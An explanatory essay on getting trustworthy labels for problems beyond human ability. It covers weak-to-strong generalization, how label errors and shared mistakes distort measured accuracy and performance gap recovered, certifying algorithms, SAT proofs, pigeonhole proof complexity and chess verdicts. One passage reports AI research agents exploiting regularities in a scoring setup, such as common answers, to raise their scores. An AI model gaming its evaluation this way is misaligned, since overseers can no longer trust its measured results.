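# Checkable proofs and trusted engine verdicts as labels for problems beyond human ability

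## Testing AI on problems that people cannot grade

Researchers usually test an AI model by giving it questions and comparing its answers with known answers, called labels. People supply most labels, such as a mathematician's worked solution or a rater's judgement that one reply is better than another. This works as long as somebody can produce the right answer or at least recognise it. For problems beyond any person's ability, researchers need another source of correct labels, and the main candidates are computer programs. Some programs output evidence along with an answer, and a much simpler program can check that evidence. Others, such as chess engines, output only the answer, so users have to trust the program.

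Training depends on people in the same way. Developers shape language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human rater could reliably tell whether that code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

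### Easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization

One response is to train a model only on easier problems, which people can label reliably, and hope that it also does well on hard ones. This ability is called easy-to-hard generalization. A good score on easy problems cannot show that a model has it, as an example from graph theory shows. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. It is two-colourable if every vertex can be painted red or green so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

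Suppose a model trains on graphs with at most four vertices. In graphs this small, the only thing that can prevent a two-colouring is a triangle, meaning three vertices all joined to one another. A model that has learned the rule "no triangle, therefore two-colourable" therefore gets every training question right. The rule fails for five vertices joined in a ring, which has no triangle and no two-colouring, but no number of extra four-vertex questions would have exposed the error. A researcher would catch this mistake because labels for larger graphs are easy to get. For problems beyond human ability, the researcher has the same reason to test the model but no labels to test it against.

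Burns and colleagues mention easy-to-hard generalization as a relative of the problem they set out to study, which has unreliable labels throughout instead of reliable labels that stop at some level of difficulty. They gave the name weak-to-strong generalization to what happens when a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up better than the supervisor. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they built an analogy in which a small model plays the part of the human. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label fresh examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those flawed labels, and, for comparison, trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The measure of success was the share of the gap that the student closed:

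performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

In an invented example, a supervisor is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, so the student recovers half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In the experiments, GPT-4 also recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 labelled its training data. An extra training term that encourages confident predictions raised that share to nearly 80%. Plain fine-tuning on weak labels recovered much less when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people prefer.

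Every quantity in that formula requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there will be no ground truth for tasks that superhuman models solve and humans cannot evaluate, and that they used it for the sake of the experiment. They also warn that their strong models had probably seen human answers to similar questions during pretraining, which may make the results look too good. So the experiments show strong models outperforming their weak supervisors on questions that people could already answer.

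*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error and proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model beats its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Researchers would still have to measure whether a particular model meets those assumptions on problems that nobody can grade.

The model can't easily supply its own answer key either. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied training methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Performance rose and then fell under all of them, because such rewards amplify the model's initial preferences, whether right or wrong. Majority votes would be even worse as test labels, since the score would only measure how consistent the model is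 with itself. He and colleagues got better results with rewards from outside the model, on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, but they call this evidence preliminary.

### Expert-written tests are running out

Labels can also run short well before every problem is beyond people, because models catch up with the questions experts have written. FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a current example. Its top level, Tier 4, contains the problems that mathematicians found hardest to write and solve. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each after some weeks of work on a small research question whose answer a program can compare with a stored one.

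When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that some model has answered each problem correctly on at least one attempt. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected and removed problems along the way, and OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, had access to some of the problems and solutions. Even so, a test that nearly every strong model will soon pass is of little use for evaluating the next one.

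Some of the expert labels were also wrong, even though specialists had written and vetted the problems on topics they chose themselves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. The June 2026 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, including seven from Tier 4, which left 43 in that tier. According to 量子位, Epoch screened the problems with two AI models before mathematicians reviewed each one.

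Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) goes beyond expert-written questions with a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which have no answer key. A model gets credit only for a proof or disproof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a program can check each proof. Epoch requires this because people need enormous effort to verify an ordinary written proof. Of five models, each with a budget of $300 per problem, only GPT-6 Astra solved any, and it solved two. However, proofs can become much longer in Lean. Epoch describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

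On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to 372 long-standing problems, in more than 700 papers, far more than mathematicians could quickly grade. They will probably need years to work out what the papers achieve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), and only 127 of the solutions come with Lean proofs, code that guarantees their logical consistency. OpenAI has withdrawn three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, according to the commentator Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). That is a small number, but mathematicians have had little time to check the rest.

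### Two kinds of answer

Chess engines and logic solvers can both answer questions that people can't answer unaided, but a logic solver can provide a proof that people can check, while they usually have to trust a chess engine's verdict.

A strong chess engine may report that White is better by 1.8 pawns in a complicated position. It gets this number by searching through many possible continuations and estimating how good the resulting positions are. People cannot tell from the number whether it is right. A grandmaster may find it plausible, but that opinion is weak evidence in positions where the engine outplays grandmasters. A second engine may agree, but engines built on similar principles can make the same mistakes. A label should record whether the position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play, so the researcher must also decide what score counts as winning. The engine's report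 is a black-box verdict, meaning an answer given without evidence that an outsider could check, even if the engine is open-source and anyone can read its code.

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Take this formula:

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)

The solver answers yes and returns an assignment: a true, b false, c true. Anyone can check the answer by substituting these values. The first bracket holds because a is true, the middle one because c is true, and the last because b is false. Real formulas may have millions of variables, and finding an assignment can be extremely hard, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. The check works however the solver found the assignment, even if its code is full of mistakes.

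A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. If the answer is "yes", the solver can output such an assignment as a certificate, which is evidence that lets a separate program, called the checker, confirm the answer. A "no" needs a different kind of certificate, because the checker cannot try every assignment when the formula has many variables. For some questions, no short certificate may exist.

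### Certifying algorithms

Computer scientists developed this idea for ordinary software long before anyone wanted labels for superhuman AI. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, a certificate that a bug has not corrupted that output. Its introductory example is testing whether a graph can be two-coloured. A conventional program returns only yes or no, while a certifying program also returns a colouring with each yes and an odd cycle (a closed loop with an odd number of edges) with each no.

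A reader can run the algorithm by hand on the five-vertex ring, with the vertices numbered 1 to 5 in order. If vertex 1 is red, its neighbours, 2 and 5, must be green, which forces 3 (next to 2) and 4 (next to 5) to be red. But an edge joins 3 and 4, so the colouring fails. The program then traces 3 and 4 back to vertex 1, from 3 to 2 to 1 and from 4 to 5 to 1. Those four edges and the edge between 3 and 4 form a five-edge loop, which the program returns as its certificate.

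The checker only has to confirm that every edge of the loop occurs in the graph, that the loop returns to where it began, and that the number of edges is odd. The two colours must alternate along a loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours. A user who understands that argument can accept the "no" without knowing how the program searched. McConnell and colleagues insist that a simple checker is not enough, because the user must also understand why the certificate proves the answer.

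Two properties of a checker matter here:

- **Soundness**: the checker never accepts evidence for a false claim. A checker that forgot to confirm that the edges occur in the graph would be unsound, because a program could invent a triangle and "prove" that any graph has no two-colouring.
- **Completeness**: every true claim has evidence that the checker will accept. A checker that accepted only triangles would be sound but incomplete. It would never approve a false claim, yet no certificate could get the five-vertex ring past it.

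For two-colouring, completeness rests on the theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. Someone with an accepted certificate doesn't need to know this theorem, because they rely only on soundness. If completeness fails, some correct answers will have no certificate that the checker accepts, but no accepted answer becomes wrong. Completeness also does not guarantee that a program will find a certificate in reasonable time. When the checker rejects a certificate, the answer may be wrong, or only the certificate may be.

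Even a sound checker depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for an accepted answer to be right. For the odd cycle, it includes the checker's code, the compiler, the hardware and the step that reads in the graph, since checking the wrong graph is useless. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* shows how far developers can shrink the trusted base. CakeML is a programming language with a verified compiler, and its developers have used it to build checkers that are mathematically proved correct down to the machine code. The annual SAT solving competitions use some of these checkers to audit solvers' outputs. Users must still trust, among other things, the definitions of the input format and the problem, the formal model of the computer, and the software used to carry out the proofs. For a chess engine's verdict, the trusted base is the whole engine, including its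 judgement of positions no human understands.

Software testers also face a shortage of labels. They usually run a program on inputs with known answers, but *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, points out that such inputs are scarce for the very tasks that make a program worth writing. In the algorithm library LEDA, a function for testing planarity (whether a graph can be drawn on a flat page with no crossing edges) contained an error that surfaced only after years of intensive use. A certifying program, which returns a checkable proof with each answer, can be tested on every input it receives.

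McConnell and colleagues argue that the bare yes or no of a conventional program gives no real information about a graph. That seems too strong, because if a program has been right in thousands of cases that people could check, its next answer is also good evidence. People trust chess engines on roughly these grounds. But this reasoning assumes that the engine stays reliable in cases people can't check, which is what researchers want to test in the AI model.

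The argument for using certificates as labels rests on two claims. The first is that checked labels are more reliable than black-box verdicts. Whether they are depends on how often solvers and checkers have bugs and on whether the checked statement matches the intended question. The second is that the extra reliability matters for conclusions about generalization. It may not, because a few wrong labels may barely change a score, though they could distort it badly if they cluster among the hardest problems. Someone might still prefer the engine because it returns a verdict on every position within seconds and with little compute. A researcher who insists on certificates has to leave out every question for which none was found, and those may be the hard questions the test was meant to cover.

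## How wrong and missing labels change a measured result

Scoring a model against imperfect labels measures how often the model agrees with the labels, which may differ from how often it is right. The difference is easiest to work out for yes/no questions, because there a wrong answer always matches a wrong label. Let a be the model's true accuracy and ε the label error rate, the share of test items with wrong labels. The model earns a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong.

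Suppose the mistakes are independent, so that the model is no more likely to go wrong on a mislabelled item than on any other. On average, its measured accuracy m is then

m = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

For a = 0.95 and ε = 0.03 this gives 0.9215 + 0.0015 = 0.923. The measured result is nearly three points below a because the model answers almost all the mislabelled items correctly, and those answers are marked wrong.

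An error rate of 3% is realistic for human-made labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets, and 6% in the validation set of the image collection ImageNet. Correcting the labels did not change the overall rankings of models, although two image classifiers, NASNet and ResNet-18, swap places on corrected labels.

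If the mistakes are independent and ε is known, a researcher can recover the true accuracy by rearranging the formula to a = (m − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.923 back into 0.95. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version for language models that grade other models' answers, with separate rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. In its example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it above that.

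Estimating those two rates requires items that people have graded correctly. In one case, it took about 200 such items to narrow the accuracy estimate to a range of 0.1. No such items exist for problems that nobody can grade.

### When the model and the labeller make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. Let s be the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. The model then loses a point on the other ε − s mislabelled items, which it got right, and gains one on each of the s items, so

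m = a − ε + 2s

For a model that makes at least as many mistakes as the labeller, s can range from 0 to ε, and m from a − ε to a + ε. With the same numbers as before, m can range from 0.92 to 0.98. Independent mistakes give 0.923, almost the bottom of that range, so nearly any tendency to share mistakes raises the score.

In the extreme case, a student reproduces the labeller's answers exactly. It scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 97%, the same as the labeller's. A student that is always right scores only 97%. The test therefore ranks the less accurate student higher, and a larger test would not correct the ranking.

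Language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, whose questions had three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the labelling model and lowered the scores of more accurate ones, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the labelling model got wrong.

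It is less clear how far this applies to a chess engine, which is built quite differently from a language model. But a language model that learned chess from engine analysis could pick up the engine's blind spots along with its strengths. A model that learned only from human games probably would not, so a comparison between the two would favour the first for reasons unrelated to skill.

Taking a vote among several labellers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, and concluded that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. By that formula, adding more such judges could never bring the total above 1/0.21, or about 4.8 independent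 judges. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of their comparisons where the fuller analysis found no significant difference. If a student's errors had the same correlation of 0.21 with the labeller's, the 95% student above would score about 0.939 instead of 0.923.

Correcting for a known ε does not solve this, because the correction assumes that errors are independent. If the student shares every mistake and scores 0.98, the corrected accuracy is 0.95/0.94, or 101%. A researcher can see that 101% is wrong, but most wrong corrections give plausible values. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. One judge was barely better than chance at grading Gemma 3 12B's biology answers and clearly better at grading Qwen 2.5 7B's. In the benchmark's harder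 case for judges, applying one correction to both models gave a difference with the wrong sign, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately for each model, which again requires items with trusted answers.

Wrong labels can also cluster among the hardest questions, where a test of generalization depends on correct labels. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong labels, all among the 100 hardest. Only 3% of all the labels are wrong, but 30% of those on the hard questions are. A model that is truly 90% accurate on the hard questions would score about 66% on them if its mistakes were independent of the labeller's, so it would seem to have failed to generalize. A model that is truly 60% accurate on them would score 90% if it shared all 30 of the labeller's mistakes, and its failure to generalize would be hidden.

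### What this does to performance gap recovered

Researchers often report generalization as a ratio of differences between scores, and label errors can distort such a ratio much more than a single score. The standard measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), introduced by Burns and colleagues, which is the share of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student closes. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopts it unchanged, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on raising it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. On a test of which chatbot reply people prefer, two of the human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

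In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, so the true PGR is 0.5. If 3% of test labels are wrong and all three models' mistakes are independent of the labeller's, every difference between two scores is multiplied by 1 − 2ε = 0.94. This factor cancels in the PGR, which stays at 0.5. If the models share the labeller's mistakes to different degrees, each score can move by up to 0.03 in either direction, independently of the others.

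| Which models share the labeller's mistakes | Weak | Student | Ceiling | Measured PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.50 |
| None more than chance | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.782 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling shares all, others at chance | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.830 | 0.40 |
| Student shares all, others at chance | 0.594 | 0.730 | 0.782 | 0.72 |
| Weak and ceiling share all, student none | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.830 | 0.20 |
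| Student shares all, weak and ceiling none | 0.570 | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.80 |

The same true result can therefore be measured as anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The last two rows are contrived, but the row with the overstated ceiling is easy to imagine. A ceiling model needs correct labels for the hard problems, and if a chess engine supplies them, the model learns the engine's mistakes. A test that uses the same engine then overstates the ceiling and makes the student's generalization look worse than it is.

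A student model can also copy mistakes from the supervisor that supplies its training labels. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, students often agreed with their supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right, so they had learned some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer of them. If the test labels had also come from the supervisor, copied errors would have counted as correct. This would have raised the smaller students' scores more and made the benefit of size look smaller than it was. Burns and colleagues avoided this by scoring every model against correct answers.

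Wrong labels distort a measured result more when methods are optimised against them. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents could not see the labels but could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so a method could gain as much from matching a wrong label as from matching a right one. Wen and colleagues don't report this problem, but they did catch the agents exploiting other regularities, such as the most common answer to a maths problem often being correct. One of the agents' best methods gained half a point on a production-scale model, which was within the noise. They attribute this to a weak signal from the base model.

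### How far an audit can bound the error rate

To learn about ε, a researcher could check n of the engine's labels against exact answers. If the true error rate were ε, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives ε ≈ 3/n, so a sample with no errors is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any error rate below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were tempted to call the risk zero after a series of operations without complications.

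Under this rule, an audit that finds no errors in 100 labels bounds ε only at 3%, the same error rate that let the PGR range from 0.2 to 0.8. The worst-case range in that example is 0.5 ± 10ε, so the researcher would need to audit 600 labels and find no errors to narrow it to between 0.45 and 0.55.

The bound also holds only for the kind of item that the researcher audited. In chess, exact answers come from tablebases, which list the outcome of every position with few pieces. Agreement with a tablebase on 600 positions shows that an engine is reliable in simple endgames, but the engine may be less reliable in crowded middlegames. To bound the error rate on the whole test, the researcher needs exact answers for a random sample of the test's own items, including the hardest ones.

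That may still be feasible when exact answers are slow to compute but not impossible to get, since 600 long computations could bound the error rate of 100,000 quick verdicts. But some of the computations may fail. If the researcher gets exact answers for only 420 of the 600 sampled items and the engine is right on all of them, it could still be wrong on all of the other 180, and the bound on ε rises from 0.5% to about 30%.

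### Missing labels

A researcher who accepts only certified labels faces that problem in the test itself. Coverage, written c, is the share of test items for which a certified label was obtained. If the model's accuracy on the certified items is A and its accuracy on the rest is U, its accuracy on all items is cA + (1 − c)U. Nobody knows U, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall accuracy lies between

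cA and cA + 1 − c

If 70% of the items have labels (c = 0.7) and accuracy on those items is 90% (A = 0.9), accuracy on all the items is between 0.63 and 0.93. Adding more items of the same kind does not narrow this range, because some of the new items will lack labels too.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) applies the same reasoning to surveys and medical trials with missing outcomes. The width of the resulting range depends only on the share of outcomes that are missing. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that no narrower range is valid without further information or assumptions.

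Most researchers avoid the range by assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the observed ones, which here would mean reporting 0.9. Manski considers this assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. He also notes that the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar worst-case approach for surveys in 1954, later thought the resulting values too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers with a wide range should admit that they cannot draw strong conclusions. That seems right for certified labels as well, though the range quickly becomes less useful as coverage falls. If one model scores 0.9 and another 0.8 on the certified items, coverage has to exceed 91% before we can be sure which model is better on the whole test.

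Certified items are probably easier than the rest. A solver fails when it runs out of time or memory, which happens on problems with many cases to rule out, and models often get these problems wrong too. Similarly, when a problem needs a long formal proof, both the person or program writing the proof and the model under test have more places to make a mistake.

Suppose a test has 500 easy and 500 hard questions, and a model answers 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 84%. If the researcher has certificates for all the easy questions but only 200 of the hard ones, coverage is 70%. Accuracy on the certified questions is 90% if the model also gets 70% of those 200 right, and higher if those 200 are the easier of the hard questions.

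One kind of answer may be harder to certify than another. A "yes" from a SAT solver comes with an assignment that is simple to check, while a "no" may need an enormous proof. If a test has 500 questions of each kind, with certificates for 480 of the yes answers and 220 of the no answers, a model that always answers yes is right on 50% of the whole test and 69% of the certified part.

The link between certification and difficulty has exceptions. A solver may get stuck on a problem because it can't express a short counting argument that settles it, while a model might find that argument at once. The link is hard to measure directly, because a problem is hard for a model if the model often gets it wrong, and nobody can tell whether the model's answers to uncertified problems are wrong.

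Even with labels, such measurements need many samples. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly selected the maths problems that a small model solved at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, two such selections overlapped by only 63% to 73%, and they projected that a 90% overlap would take 242 attempts. A researcher could instead sort items by an outside measure, such as formula size, and report accuracy and coverage at each level. That shows where the certificates run out, but any estimate for the whole test still assumes that certified and uncertified items of the same size are alike.

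### The errors that remain in certified labels

Certified labels have an error rate too, and it has two parts:

ε(certified) ≤ ε(checker) + ε(statement)

Checker error is the share of certified items on which the checker accepted evidence for a false claim because of a bug in its code or elsewhere in the trusted base. Statement error is the share on which the checker correctly accepted a true claim, but the claim did not match the original question and the resulting label is wrong. A mismatched statement can still give the right label by luck, particularly when the only options are yes and no. If 4% of statements are mismatched and half of those give the wrong label, the statement error is 2%.

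A label can be wrong because the checker failed or because the formal statement doesn't match the intended question. A second checker written by other people can catch the first kind of error but not the second, because both checkers read the same statement. Statement errors don't arise if the question was formal from the start, as when a researcher asks whether a given formula can be made true. They are most common when a person or an AI system has to translate the question from ordinary language.

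Translation can also reintroduce shared mistakes. If one language model translates the question and a similar model answers it, both may misread the same ambiguous phrase, and the student gets a point for a wrong answer with a valid proof.

### Choosing between an unknown error and a known gap

Certificates let a researcher replace an unknown amount of label error with a gap in coverage of known size. If an engine labels every problem and a fraction ε of its labels are wrong, the true accuracy lies within ε of the measured one, a range of width 2ε, but ε is a guess. If only the fraction c of problems with certificates are labelled, the range has width 1 − c + 2c·ε(certified), where ε(certified) is the error rate of those labels. The researcher can count c, and ε(certified) is hopefully small.

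If the certified labels are perfect and cover 70% of the items (c = 0.7), the range is 0.30 wide. An engine gives an equally wide range only when it mislabels 15% of the items, so in the worst case a missing label widens the range half as much as a wrong one. An engine with a true error rate of 3% gives a range of only 0.06. The engine is therefore the better choice when the claim concerns every item in the test, a good audit on similar items has bounded the engine's errors, and the student has had no chance to learn its patterns of error.

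Certificates are the better choice when nobody can audit the engine on the hard items, when the student may have learned from the engine, or when the researcher can accept a narrower claim. If a model trained on small formulas correctly answers certified questions about formulas ten times larger, it has generalized to those questions, however it does on the uncertified ones. If it fails on the certified questions, it has failed on problems harder than those it trained on, and labels for the uncertified questions would not change that.

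Researchers can also use certificates where they exist and engine verdicts for the remaining items. If certificates cover 70% of items and the engine errs on at most 10% of the others, the range shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. The engine's error rate on the certified items gives a first estimate of its error rate on the others, but this estimate will be too low if the uncertified items are also harder for the engine.

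## Which hard questions have answers that can be checked

The number of test items that can get certified labels depends partly on the solvers and partly on the kind of question. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, explains why some answers always have short evidence while others may not.

### Short evidence for "yes" and for "no"

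Complexity theorists count a certificate as short if its length is at most some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. They call this polynomial growth. If the certificate's length grows exponentially, for example as 2ⁿ, it doubles every time n rises by one, and questions of modest size need certificates that no computer could store.

NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Satisfiability, the question that SAT solvers answer, is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula true is such a certificate. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. For example, the question of whether a formula is a tautology (true under every assignment) is in coNP because a single assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is "no".

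The obvious way to certify that a formula is unsatisfiable is to list every assignment, each with a part of the formula that it violates. For 300 variables, this list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lines, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A proof can be much shorter because one step of reasoning may rule out many assignments at once.

Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, defined a proof system as any fast program that reads a string and outputs the tautology that the string proves, provided that every tautology has at least one such string. The definition also covers unsatisfiable formulas, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology. They showed that a proof system with short proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP.

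If such a system exists, every "no" answer to a satisfiability question has a short certificate. A fast program can translate any question in NP into a satisfiability question, so every "no" answer to a question in NP also has a short certificate, and NP = coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, tautologies have short certificates by definition, and the program that checks them gives such a proof system.

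Nobody knows whether NP = coNP. Cook and Reckhow conjectured that no conventional proof system has short proofs of all tautologies, and most theorists expect the two classes to differ. Beame points out in *An Introduction to Proof Complexity* that proving they differ is probably very hard, because it would also show that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is right, then for any checker, some unsatisfiable formulas will have only enormous certificates. The conjecture concerns the worst cases as formulas grow, so it doesn't settle whether a particular formula has a short proof, and many large formulas do have one.

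### Pigeonhole formulas

The best-known formulas with enormous proofs express the obvious fact that if n + 1 pigeons go into n holes, two of them must share a hole. The satisfiability version has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. One group of clauses (conditions joined by "or") requires every pigeon to be in some hole, and another forbids any two pigeons from sharing one. With three pigeons and two holes, this gives six variables and nine clauses, and no assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

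Most SAT solvers reason by a rule called resolution. From "A or x" and "B or not x", it derives "A or B", since x must be true or false. A resolution proof that a formula is unsatisfiable applies this rule until it reaches a contradiction. Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial limits the length of resolution proofs for the pigeonhole formulas. Nordström and de Rezende (2023) give a stronger result in *Lecture 20*, that the proofs grow exponentially with n while the formula grows only as n³.

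A later version of the argument, by Pavel Pudlák, takes the form of a trial. A defendant claims to have fitted n + 1 pigeons into n holes. A forgetful prosecutor asks whether particular pigeons are in particular holes and records the answers, which he may later cross out. He wins when the record shows two pigeons in one hole, or a pigeon that is in none. Because he is forgetful, he works from a book that has one page for each record he might reach, with instructions for his next step. Reading a resolution proof backwards from the contradiction gives such a book, with at most about two pages per clause, so a short proof would give a short book.

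The defendant can defeat any short book. Before the trial he secretly puts n/4 random pigeons into random holes and answers questions about them accordingly. For any other pigeon he says "no" until the record rules out half the holes, and only then chooses a hole for it. Against these answers, the prosecutor can't win unless the record at some point contains detailed information about n/4 pigeons. Each such record fits only an exponentially small share of the defendant's possible secret choices, so a book that always wins needs exponentially many pages.

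The proofs become short in extended resolution, a stronger system in which each step may also introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a longer expression. *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution* (Cook, 1976) uses such variables to remove one pigeon and one hole at a time. Any remaining pigeon in the last hole moves to the hole that the last pigeon leaves empty. The new variables describe the resulting arrangement, in which pigeon p is in hole h if it was there before, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in h. This turns an arrangement of n + 1 pigeons in n holes into one of n pigeons in n − 1 holes. Repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in a single hole, which is a contradiction.

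Cook's proof grows as n⁴. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, got this down to n³ by expressing "at most one pigeon per hole" more economically in the smaller arrangements. Their formulas for the number of clauses give these sizes:

| Holes | Clauses in the formula | Clauses added by Cook's proof | Clauses added by Grosof and colleagues' proof |
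|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 50 | 63,801 | 1,708,925 | 301,702 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

With 100 holes, the shorter proof adds only about five times as many clauses as the formula has. Grosof and colleagues also ran two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, for up to ten minutes per formula. The solvers' proofs grew exponentially, and beyond ten holes they were far longer than either handmade proof. DRAT, the standard format for solvers' proofs, allows the steps used in the shorter proof, but the solvers essentially search only for resolution proofs of these formulas.

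A researcher who relied on such a solver would therefore have no label for the 100-hole formula, although its answer is obvious. Other proof methods suit these formulas better. In cutting planes, a system that reasons with inequalities, the key step is to add up the pigeons, which shows that at least n + 1 are in the holes although at most n can fit. Hirsch (2026) covers short proofs of this kind in *Boolean Satisfiability*. Using several kinds of solver would provide labels for more problems, but each new kind of proof needs a checker that accepts it, which adds to the trusted base.

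### Why a forced win in chess needs so much evidence

A certificate that White can force checkmate has to list a winning reply to every defence, because Black may depart from any single sequence of moves. If Black has 30 legal moves each time, the certificate for a mate in three, in which Black replies twice, has 30² = 900 lines. For a mate in ten it has 30⁹, or about 2 × 10¹³, and a program that checked a million lines per second would take more than seven months to check them all.

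That count assumes that no two lines reach the same position. In practice many do, and a certificate needs only one entry for each position. Each entry must also give the number of moves left until mate, so that the checker can confirm that the number falls whatever Black plays. Without those numbers, White's instructions might repeat the same positions forever. Merging lines that reach the same position makes the certificate manageable for an ending with few pieces, but it helps much less when there are many. Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴³, according to *Formally Verified Endgame Tables* (Hurd, 2011).

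Proving a draw takes two certificates, one showing that White can avoid losing and one showing that Black can. Neither side has to make progress, so each certificate can be a set of positions in which that side is never checkmated and to which it can always return, whatever the opponent plays.

Complexity theorists study a generalized form of chess on an n × n board, with more pieces as the board grows. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n×n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete. This means that a program can solve the problem in exponential time, and that every other problem solvable in exponential time can be efficiently translated into it. If every forced win in generalized chess had a short, quickly checkable certificate, all these problems would be in NP.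 Nobody has ruled that out, but few theorists believe it.

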